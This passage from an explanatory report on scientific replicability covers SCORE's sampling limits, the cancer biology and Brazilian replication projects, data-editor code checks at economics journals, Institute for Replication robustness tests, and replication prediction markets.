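Tyner and colleagues do not recommend a single criterion, and the example supports their caution. Readers can be fairly confident that the relation is positive, but anyone deciding whether a programme based on it would be worth its cost should plan for an effect less than half as large as the original. The two estimates and their intervals convey both facts, while a single verdict of success or failure would leave one out.

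### Which papers the teams could test

SCORE's original sample of papers was largely random, but teams then chose papers that they had the expertise, time and money to replicate. Of 1,500 eligible papers, they started work on 198 and finished 164. Psychology accounted for 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications, while the shares of education and political science fell.

Teams started but did not finish replicating 34 papers. If all of them had replicated, the success rate would have been 58%, and if none had, 41%. The 1,302 papers that nobody attempted are a bigger source of uncertainty. Expensive studies are harder to repeat, so they are probably underrepresented. They might replicate better because they had more resources, or worse because nobody else has been able to check them.

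SCORE's rule of selecting only positive results creates a further bias, regression to the mean, which shrinks effects on a second test for the same reason as the winner's curse. To judge how much the rule contributed, the project recorded all the main outcomes, significant or not, in 200 of the papers. Of 3,066 outcomes, 89.6% were significant, so the rule excluded only about a tenth of them. That is unlikely to explain most of the fall in median effect size from 0.25 to 0.10. Much more of the selection could have happened earlier, when researchers decided which results to write up and journals decided which to accept.

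The papers are also between 8 and 17 years old, and journals have changed since. Miske and colleagues found that 27% of the 62 journals required data sharing in 2018 and 52% did by mid-2025. The share that checked reproducibility before publication rose from 3% to 19%. A sample from 2025 would probably include more papers whose analyses outsiders could rerun. There is less reason to expect that more findings would replicate, because data-sharing rules don't directly address small samples or unreported failures. Across the ten years of papers that SCORE sampled, the replication rate did not change significantly with the year of publication.

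### Passing one check says little about the others

Rerunning an analysis costs much less than repeating a study, so it would be useful if the result of the first predicted the result of the second. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the results of pairs of SCORE's three checks. If half of all papers passed each of two checks, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that a paper that passed one had a 65% chance of passing the other. At −0.04, the first result would be practically useless for predicting the second.

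These correlations are rough. The one between reproducibility and robustness is probably wrong, as the paper acknowledges, because SCORE selected claims for robustness testing partly on whether they had already reproduced. For the same reason, the 74% agreement among analysts may not apply to papers whose numbers nobody could reproduce. A single replication is also a noisy measure of whether an effect is real, which would weaken the correlation between replication and the other checks even if the underlying qualities were closely related.

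There are good reasons to expect only a weak relation between reproducibility and replicability. If a researcher tries twenty analyses and reports the one that worked, but shares flawless data and code, the result will reproduce exactly and then probably fail with new participants. A robustness test can catch this only if the chosen analysis was unusual. A paper on a real effect that contains a mistyped coefficient will fail the reproduction check, though the effect could easily replicate.

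The differences between disciplines fit this explanation. Economics had the lowest estimated replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%), while education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproducibility rate (25%). The education figures come from very few papers and could change a great deal with a larger sample. The economics figures are firmer, and many economics journals required authors to share data and code. Sharing these lets outsiders confirm that a paper's results follow from its data, whether or not the same effect would appear in other data.

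## Cancer biology: what it takes to repeat a laboratory experiment

In SCORE, the main obstacle to rerunning an analysis was getting the data. To repeat a laboratory experiment, a verifier also needs the right cells or animals, a full description of the procedure and the skill to carry it out. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed only 50, from 23 papers. Most of the effects it measured were much smaller than the published ones. But a laboratory can miss a real effect by doing the experiment badly, so a failed replication is hard to interpret without evidence that the verifier was competent.

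The project covered preclinical research, the work on cells and animals that helps decide which treatments to try in patients. Two drug companies had already reported low success rates in repeating such work, 25% at Bayer and 11% at Amgen. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, which set out the project's plan, pointed out that neither company had disclosed which effects it tested, how it chose them or what data it obtained. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the published findings or the companies' replications were at fault.

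### Agreeing on the protocol first

The project was a collaboration between the Center for Open Science and Science Exchange, an online marketplace for laboratory services. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) describe how it worked in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. The organisers looked for the most cited and most read cancer biology papers from 2010 to 2012. They began with 50 and added three when some proved unfeasible to repeat. All but three of the 53 had appeared in the Nature, Cell or Science families of journals. The organisers chose a few experiments from each paper, favouring those that supported its main conclusions.

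The team submitted Registered Reports for 32 of the papers. Each contained a protocol and analysis plan, which the journal eLife sent to reviewers before any experiments began. eLife always invited at least one of the original authors to take part in the review. After eLife accepted a plan, reviewers of the finished study were supposed to check whether the team had followed it and interpreted the results properly, and to ignore whether the replication had succeeded. eLife accepted 17 of the 18 completed studies it received, and the team posted the other as a preprint.

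The experiments went to 26 commercial research organisations and 22 shared facilities at universities. These laboratories had no published claim to defend and no obvious reason to want one refuted, which deals with the problem of incentives. But a neutral laboratory may have less practice with a technique than the laboratory known for it.

### How 193 experiments became 50

| Stage | Papers | Experiments |
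|---|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 53 | 193 |
| Protocol submitted for review | 32 | 97 |
| Protocol accepted | 29 | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 29 | 76 |
| Experiment completed | 23 | 50 |

The team dropped 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors, before any protocol reached a reviewer. These were more than half of all the experiments it failed to complete. Some were viable, but as costs rose, the team gave them up to save money for experiments that were further along.

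None of the 193 experiments could be repeated from the published description alone. Even a paper whose experiment needed only a few clarifications had left out catalogue numbers, cell density and some instrument settings. In one of the worst cases, the team did not know how many cells to inject into each mouse, how to inject them or on which days to measure the tumours. A verifier who guesses these details may run a different experiment.

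The team also needed the original data to decide how many animals or samples to use. It wanted at least 80% power to detect the published effect, which requires an estimate of the effect's size and of the variation between samples. Data were publicly available for four of the 193 experiments. After asking the authors, the team still had no data for 68% of the experiments, so it measured the heights of bars and error bars in published graphs. For 27% of the experiments, the paper contained only representative images or graphs, such as a photograph of one stained tissue sample. In those cases the team treated the image or graph as showing the average and tried a range of assumptions about the variation.

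For 70% of the experiments, the team had to ask for key reagents, such as cell lines, antibodies or genetically altered mice, that no supplier sold. The original researchers offered to share them in about two-thirds of these cases. One group agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry a gene into cells, but more than a year later the institutions had still not finalised the legal agreement, so the replicators made the plasmid themselves.

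Authors were extremely helpful for 26% of the experiments and unhelpful or silent for 32%. Some tracked down former colleagues and volunteered unrequested details. Others questioned the value of replication and declined to help. Authors tended to be slightly less helpful when an experiment needed more clarification, but the correlation was only −0.20.

Even with approved protocols, 51 of the 76 experiments that started needed changes, and the laboratories could make all the necessary changes in 21 of those. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that, of the 11 papers whose replications were never finished, four produced no outcomes, two produced incomplete ones, and five had some experiments completed.

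The whole process took an average of 197 weeks, almost four years, including 90 weeks of experimental work. Each experiment cost about $53,000. Errington and colleagues argue that this is small compared with what other researchers may spend building on a false finding. They also blame avoidable obstacles for part of the cost. Published protocols and plasmids already in a public repository would have saved time.

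### What the completed experiments found

An experiment often measured several things, such as tumour size and survival, so the 50 experiments yielded 158 effects. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compared these effects with the originals. For 97 of them, the original paper had claimed a positive result and given enough numbers for a full comparison. The table shows how many of these 97 succeeded by each of five criteria, most of which SCORE also used. The last column merges the effects from each paper into a single result.

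| Criterion for success | Effects (97) | Papers (19) |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled show a significant effect | 62% | 79% |
| The replication is inside a prediction interval that allows for error in both studies | 58% | 32% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | 43% | 42% |
| The replication is inside the original's 95% interval | 43% | 26% |
| The original is inside the replication's 95% interval | 18% | 26% |
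| At least three of these five | 40% | 32% |

If the original and replication results had been statistically consistent, about 87% of the replications should have been significant in the same direction as the originals. Only 43% were, and 7% were significant in the opposite direction. However, of all the positive effects, including those shown only as images, 79% went in the original direction when replicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Effects that were larger in the original papers also tended to be larger in the replications.

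The median effect, measured as a standardised difference like Cohen's d, fell 85%, from 2.96 in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications. Effects as large as 2.96 are possible in cells grown in a dish, where conditions are tightly controlled, but the original experiments also had a median sample size of only eight. When two groups of four are compared, d must reach about 1.73 to be statistically significant, so significant results could greatly overstate the true effect, a problem known as the winner's curse.

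The exaggeration also reduced the replications' statistical power, because the team chose sample sizes based on the published effects. The median replication sample was 12, and an experiment with six in each group has only about a 10% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.43. The nonsignificant p-values were spread about as evenly as they would be if those effects did not exist, but at such low power, small effects would produce much the same spread. The evidence that the original papers overstated their effects is much stronger than the evidence that the effects are absent.

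In the replications, only 12% of the positive effects from animal experiments were significant in the same direction, compared with 54% for other experiments. This is probably because the original animal effects were smaller, since the median effect shrank by a similar proportion in both groups. None of the 15 original animal experiments reported blinding, which keeps the people measuring an outcome from knowing which animals were treated, and only one reported assigning animals at random. The replicators reported random assignment in 13 of the 15 and blinding in five.

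Original null results replicated more often, with 12 of 15 replicating on at least three criteria. But a null result is easy to repeat with a small sample, since an underpowered experiment will usually find no significant effect. When Errington and colleagues pooled the original and new data, five of the 15 showed a significant effect. That matters when the null result is a claim that a drug isn't toxic. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic test that selects ideas for clinical trials. The project suggests that the test passes many findings that do not hold up, but they point out that it does not show how often the test misses real effects, which then never reach patients.

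### Was the finding wrong, or the laboratory?

Some of the original authors criticised the project's assessment of their work, according to *From the Catastrophic Objective Irreproducibility of Cancer Research*, a review of the field. One possible objection is that the hired laboratories lacked skills that the original researchers had learned through long practice and never written down. Psychologists had raised a similar objection, but revising the protocols on expert advice made little difference in psychology. That result offers limited reassurance here, because growing tumours in mice takes more manual skill than showing people a video.

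Errington and colleagues answered that they had hired laboratories with suitable equipment and expertise, used the original materials where they could and had experts review the protocols. They also checked whether replications did better when the original authors had shared materials or given good advice, or when a particular type of laboratory ran them. None of these factors had a consistent, significant association with success. With only 23 papers and several overlapping factors, this analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In a more direct test, the original and new laboratories would both run the registered protocol in parallel.

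Another dispute concerned cell lines. For a replication on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the team couldn't obtain all the original lines and proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers raised no concerns. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells might explain this. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although the original study had used the same timing. They wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive", but the team refused. The cell lines may well have mattered, since tumours of the same type can respond differently to a drug. But the reviewers had accepted the experiment as a fair test before they saw the result, and the proper response to their new hypothesis is to test the drug on both sets of cells.

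Unfinished experiments do not test the original claim. One paper had reported that some tumour cells turn into blood-vessel cells that help the tumour grow, and that killing these vessel cells shrinks it. To repeat this, a laboratory had to insert a gene that would make the vessel cells vulnerable to a drug. The protocol required a fluorescent marker to show the gene in at least 80% of the cells before the laboratory implanted them in mice. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped. Without that threshold, it might have implanted cells that mostly lacked the gene, seen no shrinkage and reported a failed replication.

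This kind of threshold works much like a positive control, a part of the experiment that should give a known result if the technique is working. Someone testing whether a new drug kills tumour cells can treat another dish with a drug already known to kill them. If those cells survive too, something is wrong with the procedure, and the result for the new drug means little.

Doubts about a laboratory's competence weaken the evidence from a failed replication much more than the evidence from a successful one. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a competent replication has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive. If the laboratory is certainly competent, a failure lowers the chance that the claim is true to 17%. If there is a 40% chance that the laboratory cannot make the technique work and will find nothing whether or not the claim is true, a failure lowers it only to 35%.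 A success raises it to 94% in both cases, because a laboratory that finds nothing cannot produce a false success. However, a careless laboratory can also create false positives, for example by contaminating its samples, and this would weaken the evidence from a success.

A positive control can remove some of this doubt, but its effect should be about as hard to detect as the one being tested. A drug that kills nearly every cell will produce a visible result even if the experiment is done poorly, so it is weak evidence that the laboratory could detect a smaller effect. The control also needs to be in the protocol from the start, because a verifier who has already seen the result has an incentive to look for faults in the procedure if the result is disappointing, and not to look if it is the refutation they hoped for.

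Quality checks can also rescue an experiment. In a test of a cancer drug, the protocol used tumour cells engineered to glow, so that treatment could begin once the light from each mouse reached a set level. The mice became ill, but the light never appeared. The laboratory selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to work out the timing and completed the experiment. It published the failed first attempt and the pilot along with the final result, so readers could see how much the procedure had changed.

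### Several laboratories for each experiment

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which released its results in 2025, addressed the problem of competence by having several laboratories repeat the same experiment. *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Amaral, Neves and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in three laboratories each. If each laboratory had a 40% chance of failing to make a technique work, and these failures were independent, all three would fail about 6% of the time. The failures would not be independent if the original paper had omitted a crucial step, because every laboratory might then make the same mistake. Using several laboratories also shows how much a result varies between them, which a single replication cannot show.

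The Brazilian team also chose its papers differently from the cancer project, which had picked highly cited papers, whose results may be more surprising than most and so less likely to replicate. The Brazilian team started from a random sample of life sciences articles by researchers in the country, as eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?* explains, and looked for common methods that many laboratories could use. Neves, Carneiro and colleagues (2020), in *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, call the sample of experiments "quasi-random" and say it covers articles from a 20-year period. This should give a better picture of ordinary research, but only of research that uses the chosen methods.

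The project ended up using three methods. One measures how many cells in a dish are alive and active, another measures gene activity, and the third puts rodents in a raised maze to gauge their anxiety. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* reported that a grant of about US$275,000 was meant to pay for the replications. At least 180 were planned, which leaves at most about $1,500 for each, so the project must have depended heavily on staff and equipment the laboratories already had.

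*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* reports that 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. In an earlier version of the paper, 96 of these replications, covering 47 experiments, qualified as valid tests, or about two per experiment instead of the planned three. The revised version lists 90, which means more than a third of the replications did not qualify, even though the team had deliberately chosen common methods. A project that sent each experiment to one laboratory and accepted every result could have counted many invalid replications as evidence about the original claims.

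## Economics and political science journals that require data and code

A verifier needs only the authors' files and a computer to rerun a statistical analysis, but SCORE's researchers obtained data for just 24% of the papers they tried. Some leading journals in economics and political science now require authors to provide data and code before publication, and most of them also have someone run the code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports independent teams' tests of 110 recent articles from 12 journals that require sharing. About 85% reproduced. When the teams tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant.

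### From a promise to a rerun

The weakest journal policies only require authors to state that they will share their data on request. Stricter journals require authors to deposit data and code in a public archive. The strictest also run the deposited code before publication and compare the output with the article. A data editor, who enforces the journal's rules on data and code, usually does this check.

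When authors only promise to share their data on request, they can decide who gets to check their work. By the time a request arrives, the article has been published and they have little to gain from answering. They may have lost the files, or they may help a friend and ignore a critic. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica and colleagues requested data from researchers who had offered it in their biomedical articles, and only a small minority sent any.

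*Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, published by the publishers' association STM, reports on an audit in which every *Science* article examined had a data availability statement, but only 69% shared data online or in the supplement. Many authors also left out code.

When a journal requires authors to deposit their data and code, they can no longer refuse to share them. The files may still not work. For example, the code may need a data set that exists only on the author's laptop, and nobody will notice until an outsider tries to run it. Rerunning the code before publication finds such problems while the authors still have a strong reason to fix them.

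The TOP Guidelines, the Center for Open Science's standards for journals, follow a similar progression. Under the 2025 revision, a journal can ask authors to disclose whether data and code are available, to share and cite them, or to have an independent party certify the deposit. Rerunning the analysis is a separate practice in the guidelines, so a deposit can be certified without anyone having run the code. The data-sharing policy that NIH introduced in 2023 works through funding instead of publication. Applicants must submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, and NIH expects them to follow it. This is a firmer commitment than an offer to answer emailed requests, because a funder can enforce it, but it doesn't require anyone to rerun the results.

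### One article's passage at the American Economic Association

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, has had a data and code policy since 2005. It appointed its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber, in 2018, and his laboratory at Cornell University began checking articles in 2019.

Suppose an AEA journal has conditionally accepted an article by two economists who linked public census tables to confidential tax records. The referees have probably never seen the data or code. The economists now upload a replication package and submit a form with the final manuscript. The AEA Data Editor starts the checks only after the editorial office receives these materials.

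The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires the package to include the raw data, if the authors may share them, and the code that cleans the data and produces the results. Authors must supply the cleaning code even if they can't share the raw data. They must also include a README file that explains how to obtain anything missing, what software to use and how long the programs take to run. The cleaning code matters because researchers make many consequential choices, such as whom to exclude and what counts as income, before the main analysis, and readers can't see those choices if the package begins with a finished data set.

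An undergraduate will probably run the code submitted with an article. AEA Data Editor's *impacts of aea data editing* reports a workload of about 400 articles a year, and says that students with around 20 hours of training do almost all the checks. They write a report for the authors, who correct the package and send it back. Most articles need no more than two rounds. The students' inexperience is useful in one respect, since other outsiders would probably also struggle with instructions the students can't follow. The students don't judge the economics, and Brodeur and colleagues note that data editors' teams don't look for coding errors or test robustness.

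Under the instructions that accompany the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the authors divide their files into a public archive for the code and census tables and a private one for the tax records. They should then confirm that the two archives together contain everything the analysis needs. They must keep the private archive for at least five years after publication.

The AEA Data Editor may still be able to see the confidential files. If the authors' agreement with the tax agency allows it, he can sign a non-disclosure agreement, then either receive the data through a secure upload or log in to the authors' computers, and delete any copy after the check. Some agreements cover a whole research group, which can temporarily add him as a member. He can also apply to the agency for access himself.

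If none of this works, the data editor can look for someone who already has access to the data. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* excludes anyone who took part in the project and requires the verifier to disclose conflicts of interest. The verifier takes no code or instructions from the authors, works only from the README and reports to the data editor. This happens about a dozen times a year, according to Vilhuber's *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* (2025). For example, researchers outside Europe get only a 95% sample of a large German household survey, and Cornell had been unable to accept the terms of use, according to the AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023). A verifier in Europe could run the code on the same data the authors used.

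Sometimes nobody suitable has access to the data, and the journal's editor must decide whether to publish without a rerun. The Econometric Society, another publisher of economics journals, partly addresses this problem in *Before submitting your paper*, which requires authors exempt from sharing data to either give the data editor temporary access or supply an artificial data set on which the code will run. Artificial data can reveal errors that stop the code from running, but the results may differ from those in the article, so a successful run doesn't confirm the published numbers.

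Confidential data may now be a bigger obstacle to reproduction than bad code at journals with strict rules. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of nearly 500 articles in *Management Science*, which found that more than 95% could be reproduced if the data and software were accessible. A ban on confidential data would make it possible to check more articles, but would also exclude research that depends on tax or medical records.

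The checks also require authors to document every step, often years later, which is why Vilhuber advises them to organise a project for reproduction from its first day. Many authors have research assistants who prepare the package, so the burden probably falls hardest on those who don't. The AEA pays the students, and Cornell contributes the computing time. The data editor expects budget cuts.

### What outside teams found in 110 articles

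Brodeur founded the Institute for Replication in 2021, partly because of his experience as a master's student. In *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust* (Klemin, 2025), an article from one of the institute's funders, he says he ran 1,000 regressions on whether smoking bans reduced smoking, and 950 showed no effect. The other 50 are about as many as chance alone would produce. He reported no significant effect in his thesis, then found published papers that claimed large effects, often from the same data.

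The institute gets most of its checks from "replication games", one-day events open to researchers and graduate students. Organisers put participants into small teams by subfield and, about three weeks ahead, offer each team around five articles. The team picks one, studies the package, spends the day testing the results and later submits a report. The work usually continues well beyond the event. Teams averaged 13 active days, though this varied enormously. The games produced 83 of the 110 reports, and the other 27 came from researchers whom the institute's board had recommended.

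The 79 economics and 31 political science articles appeared in 2022 and 2023. In its 85% reproducibility rate, the institute did not count wrong file paths or missing software packages as failures, and the teams fixed these themselves. The other 15% had incomplete materials, or code that crashed or gave inconsistent results. That share is surprisingly large, since data editors had already rerun the code for most of the articles. Three of the 12 journals do not run such checks, which may explain some of the failures. Other failures may involve confidential data that the data editor saw but the public package lacks.

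The teams could often check only the last stage of the work, because most packages lacked the raw data, the cleaning code or both. Brodeur and colleagues put the share of packages with both at about 30% in one passage and 45% in another.

The teams found non-trivial coding errors in 26 of the 110 articles. Rerunning the code would only have repeated these errors. Many did not change the conclusions, but the serious ones included large numbers of duplicated observations and a treatment variable that was wrong for many or all of the people or places studied. The true number of articles with errors is probably higher, because the teams could have missed some and often had no data-cleaning code to inspect.

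To test robustness, the teams changed the analysis and recorded whether each significant estimate kept its direction and a p-value below .05. The results depended on what they changed:

| Change to the analysis | Significant estimates that survived | Estimates tested |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% | 973 |
| Definition of the main explanatory variable | 78% | 160 |
| Estimation method | 76% | 348 |
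| Sample, for example by dropping outliers | 64% | 966 |
| Definition of the outcome variable | 45% | 96 |
| New data added | 87% | 370 |
| All changes | 72% | 2,695 |

The 45% rests on only 96 estimates, all from economics. Even if these were independent, the margin of error would put the figure between about 35% and 55%, and estimates from the same article are not independent. Redefining an outcome can also make a real effect harder to detect. For example, recording only whether each person's income is above or below a cutoff discards most of the information about income, and an effect that was significant may no longer be.

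The 87% for new data isn't directly comparable to the lower replication rates in psychology and SCORE, because the new data could be later waves of the same survey, added to the original observations. Such a test is much closer to the original study than an experiment with entirely new participants.

The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the published size, and most of the lost significance did not come from effects vanishing. An estimate can lose significance even if the effect stays the same size. For example, an effect of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0 has a p-value of .046. If another method finds the same effect with a standard error of 1.1, the p-value rises to .07, and the estimate counts as not robust. The published articles had an unusual number of estimates just past the significance threshold, where a small change can make them insignificant. The reanalyses did not have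 this excess, which Brodeur and colleagues consider strong evidence of publication bias in the original articles.

The losses were also spread across the sample. The median article lost 22% of its significant results, three articles lost all of them, and only 3.6% lost none. Readers can therefore expect some of the evidence in one of these articles to hold up, but should be wary of a conclusion that depends on a single estimate.

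### Weak checks and hostile ones

Six groups of analysts independently examined which features of the articles and teams were associated with robustness. Their clearest finding was that teams with more coding experience found fewer robust results. Brodeur and colleagues compare experienced verifiers to a detective with a trained eye, and infer that robustness would probably have been lower if equally qualified teams had checked every article. Almost half the participants were graduate students. On average, participants were three years past their doctorates, compared with 11 years for the original authors.

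On this interpretation, an article may pass because the check was weak. A beginner might add a control variable, see little change and declare the result robust, while someone who has built similar data sets might notice that the sample includes the same firms twice. The overall 72% therefore depends partly on who took part in the games, and a pass from a novice team should count for less than one from an experienced team.

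Experienced verifiers might also be better at finding an analysis that breaks a result. A verifier who selectively reports the analyses that come out insignificant is doing what Brodeur and colleagues call reverse specification searching, which is p-hacking in the opposite direction. If a result survives 18 of 20 reasonable alternative analyses, a verifier who reports only the other two makes it appear to fail every time.

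The institute tells teams that their goal is not to show that a result fails, and it asks them to choose changes that make statistical and theoretical sense. Brodeur or another board member usually reads each report, mainly for tone and structure. The original authors see it before release, and the institute publishes any response alongside it. About two-thirds of participants said contact with the authors had improved their report. After mediation, some disagreement remained over 23% of the articles.

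These safeguards help, but they rely heavily on good faith. The teams chose their own analyses when they already had the data, whereas SCORE's replication teams had to register a plan before they started. A similar rule would make selective reporting easier to spot, though it could stop a team from following up an error it had not anticipated.

Some evidence suggests that the teams were not trying to refute the articles. Only 3.6% said they had chosen an article because they doubted its main results, and the more experienced teams were less likely to choose one for that kind of reason. Experienced teams are therefore unlikely to have found less robustness simply because they picked suspicious articles. But the teams reported these motives themselves, and their answers don't show whether experience made them better at finding real weaknesses or only at making results fail.

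### How much credit the policies deserve

Brodeur and colleagues also measured how sharing had changed at the 12 journals, taking ten empirical articles a year from each. The share of articles with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to close to 90% in 2021–2023. These figures count every package, whether or not its code runs.

At journals that appointed a data editor during the period, much of the improvement came within the first year. This timing is better evidence for the policies than a comparison between journals, because a field's general willingness to share should not jump in the year that one journal changes its rules. But a journal may also tighten other rules when it hires a data editor, so the appointment may not account for all of the improvement.

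*Scaling Reproducibility*, which used AI to rerun the analyses in articles from three political science journals, found that the reproducibility rate rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted transparency rules to 79.8% afterwards. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rules, because older code has had longer to stop working as software changes. Still, a difference of 50 percentage points is hard to attribute to ageing software alone, and compulsory deposits can help by making code available to rerun.

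The 85% rate is much weaker evidence about economics and political science as a whole. Brodeur and colleagues call their sample highly selective and say it may give an optimistic upper bound. The sample comes from prominent journals that enforce their rules, and it over-represents articles that use public data. About a quarter of the teams considered how long the work would take when choosing an article, so difficult analyses may be missing too. Few journals in either field require data and code, and fewer check that results reproduce. Vilhuber also helped design the study, and five of the 12 journals belong to the AEA, so he was helping to evaluate a system he runs. However, outside teams did the checks.

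Supporters hope the prospect of a check will change what authors do before they submit. Jordan Dworkin, who recommended a grant to the institute, told Klemin that a researcher whose data will stay private can run ten versions of an analysis and publish the best. A 50% chance that the institute will examine the work would make that much less attractive. The argument is plausible, but few authors have faced a chance close to 50%. The articles from 2022 and 2023 also still had too many estimates just past the significance threshold, even though their authors knew they would have to share data and code. The institute also replicated 17 papers from two issues of the *American Economic Review*, the AEA's flagship journal, and Klemin reports that many of the results were not robust.

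## Replication prediction markets

Every check described so far requires someone to redo at least part of the research. A forecast would take much less work, and if it were accurate enough, it could show which claims need checking. In a replication prediction market, researchers bet on whether studies will replicate, and the price of each bet gives an estimated probability. In markets on 103 findings, prices correctly predicted the outcome 73% of the time, but a simple rule based on the original p-values would have done just as well. Automated forecasts have been less consistently accurate.

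### How bets become a probability

The basic contract is a share that pays 1 point if a named replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. Success usually means a significant effect in the same direction as the original. A trader who gives the replication a 70% chance should buy at any price below 0.70 and sell at any price above it. Once nobody wants to trade, a price of 0.70 roughly means that the traders collectively see a 70% chance of success.

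These markets often have only a few dozen traders, so a buyer could wait days for a seller. Organisers can avoid this with an automated market maker, a program that always trades at a price set by a formula. One such formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold q₁ shares that pay on success and q₂ shares that pay on failure, the program calculates:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

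It then charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next success share is e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)), which rises as people buy success shares. The sponsor chooses the constant b, which determines how much each purchase moves the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50 and C is 69.3. A trader who believes the chance of replication is 70% buys until the price reaches 0.70. That takes 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 85 shares, and raises C to 120.4. The shares cost the difference, about 51 points, or an average of 0.60 each. The trader gains about 34 points if the replication succeeds and loses 51 if it fails, so with a 70% chance of success, the expected gain is about 8 points. Any further share would cost more than the 0.70 it is worth to this trader, so the trader maximizes expected profit by stopping when the price matches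 their belief.

The sponsor pays for this information. If traders push the price from 0.50 almost to 1 and the replication succeeds, the sponsor pays out about 69 points more than it collected, its maximum loss. A larger b makes it harder for one person to move the price but raises the maximum loss.

*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule used by Replication Markets, one of SCORE's forecasting teams. The rule set b = 100 but used base 2 for logarithms and powers. Under this rule, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes about 122 shares and costs 74 points, with an expected gain of 12 points. The sponsor can lose up to 100 points.

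### The record on 131 findings

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets on findings from the 2015 psychology project and reported them in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015). Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), pooled these markets with three later sets. In the table, a market counts as correct if its final price was at least 0.50 and the replication succeeded, or if its final price was below 0.50 and the replication failed. The last column shows how often someone would have been right by predicting, for every finding, whichever outcome turned out to be more common.

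| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Market correct | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 51% |

Traders overestimated the replication rate in every project, by 14 percentage points overall. Their predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, but 25 of the 72 they expected to succeed also failed. Gordon notes that some of those 25 may be real effects that the replications had too little power to detect.

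The original p-values, which are free to look up, also predicted replication well. Findings with a p-value of .005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets. The .005 threshold came from an earlier proposal to tighten the standard for significance, so nobody had tuned it to fit these results. Market prices did carry some further information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

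Surveys are also cheaper than markets. Before trading, participants estimated each finding's chance of replicating, and their average estimates were right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for the markets. That difference could easily be chance. The markets' advantage was clearer in the average distance between forecast and outcome, which was 0.38 for prices and 0.42 for the survey. The first hour of trading produced 65% of the eventual reduction in error.

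A later test gave weaker results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave each participant $50 to bet on whether well-known findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Students at the University of Hong Kong were running the replications. The average price implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did. Prices were on the right side of 0.50 for 18 of the 28 findings, two more than if every finding had been predicted to replicate. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. It was only 0.08 in the first of two batches, but that batch had just 12 findings, too few to support a firm conclusion. The team had not registered its analysis in advance. It concluded that running a replication is much more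 informative than forecasting its result.

### SCORE's forecasts for 3,000 papers

Replication Markets had a harder task because it had to forecast 3,000 claims, of which SCORE would replicate only about 5%. Both success and failure shares in the rest would pay nothing. This need not distort the prices. Suppose a claim has a chance s of being tested and, if tested, a chance r of success. A point spent on success shares at price p returns s × r/p on average, and one spent on failure shares returns s × (1 − r)/(1 − p). These returns are equal when p = r, whatever s is. But a trader who knew which claims SCORE would test could ignore the rest, so SCORE kept the selection secret even from the team running the market.

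Traders also had few points to spread over so many claims. Each monthly round covered about 300 claims, and a trader received 300 points, plus a bonus of up to 30% for regular participation. Moving one price from 0.50 to 0.70 would have used about a quarter of the basic allowance. The team set starting prices at 0.80 for claims with original p-values up to .001, 0.40 for those up to .01 and 0.30 for anything higher. If nobody traded on a claim, it kept this starting price, which was based only on the p-value.

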